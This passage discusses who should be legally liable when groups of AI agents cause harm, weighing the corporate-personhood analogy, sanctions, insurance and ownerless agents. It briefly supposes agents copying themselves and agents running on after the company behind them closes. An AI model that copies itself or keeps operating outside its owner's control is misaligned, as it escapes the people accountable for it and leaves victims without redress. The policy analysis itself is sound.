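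List sees corporations as a useful precedent for how the law could treat such groups. When a company causes harm, a court may be unable to hold any employee or director personally liable, which List calls a responsibility gap. The law can fill this gap by making the company itself pay compensation, and some countries also allow criminal charges against companies.

To hold a group of AI agents responsible in the same way, a court would have to know which agents belonged to it and whether it was still the same group after some of them stopped or copied themselves. The group would also need someone to represent it and money or insurance to pay compensation. List acknowledges that sanctions are a problem, because a court can take a corporation's assets but it's unclear what it could take from an AI system. Switching the agents off might protect the public, but their owner would bear the financial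 loss.

These difficulties are a reason to keep responsibility with people and companies. They choose the models, set the permissions and decide which other agents to deal with, so the prospect of paying damages encourages them to choose carefully. Reid and colleagues point out that the threat of liability or dismissal doesn't deter agents. Legal personhood works for companies partly because their owners and managers lose something when the company has to pay. If a group of agents became a separate legal person, a company could put its riskiest agents into it, give it few assets and leave victims with nobody able to pay their damages.

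Making companies pay for behaviour they could not foresee, or for failures largely due to a partner's agent, could discourage useful cooperation, especially among small companies. But contracts and insurance can spread the cost, and companies are much better placed to arrange these in advance than someone whose house burns down in such a failure.

Agents without an owner are the hardest case. An agent might keep running after the company that launched it has closed, or someone might set it up to act on its own behalf. Reid and colleagues leave the legal status of such agents to lawmakers. Franklin mentions that Argentina's government is considering whether to recognise companies run by AI. A more cautious rule would let an agent trade only if it had insurance and a named person or company responsible for it. Large marketplaces could enforce this rule by excluding agents that don't meet it,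 but it would be much harder to apply to agents that people run on their own computers.
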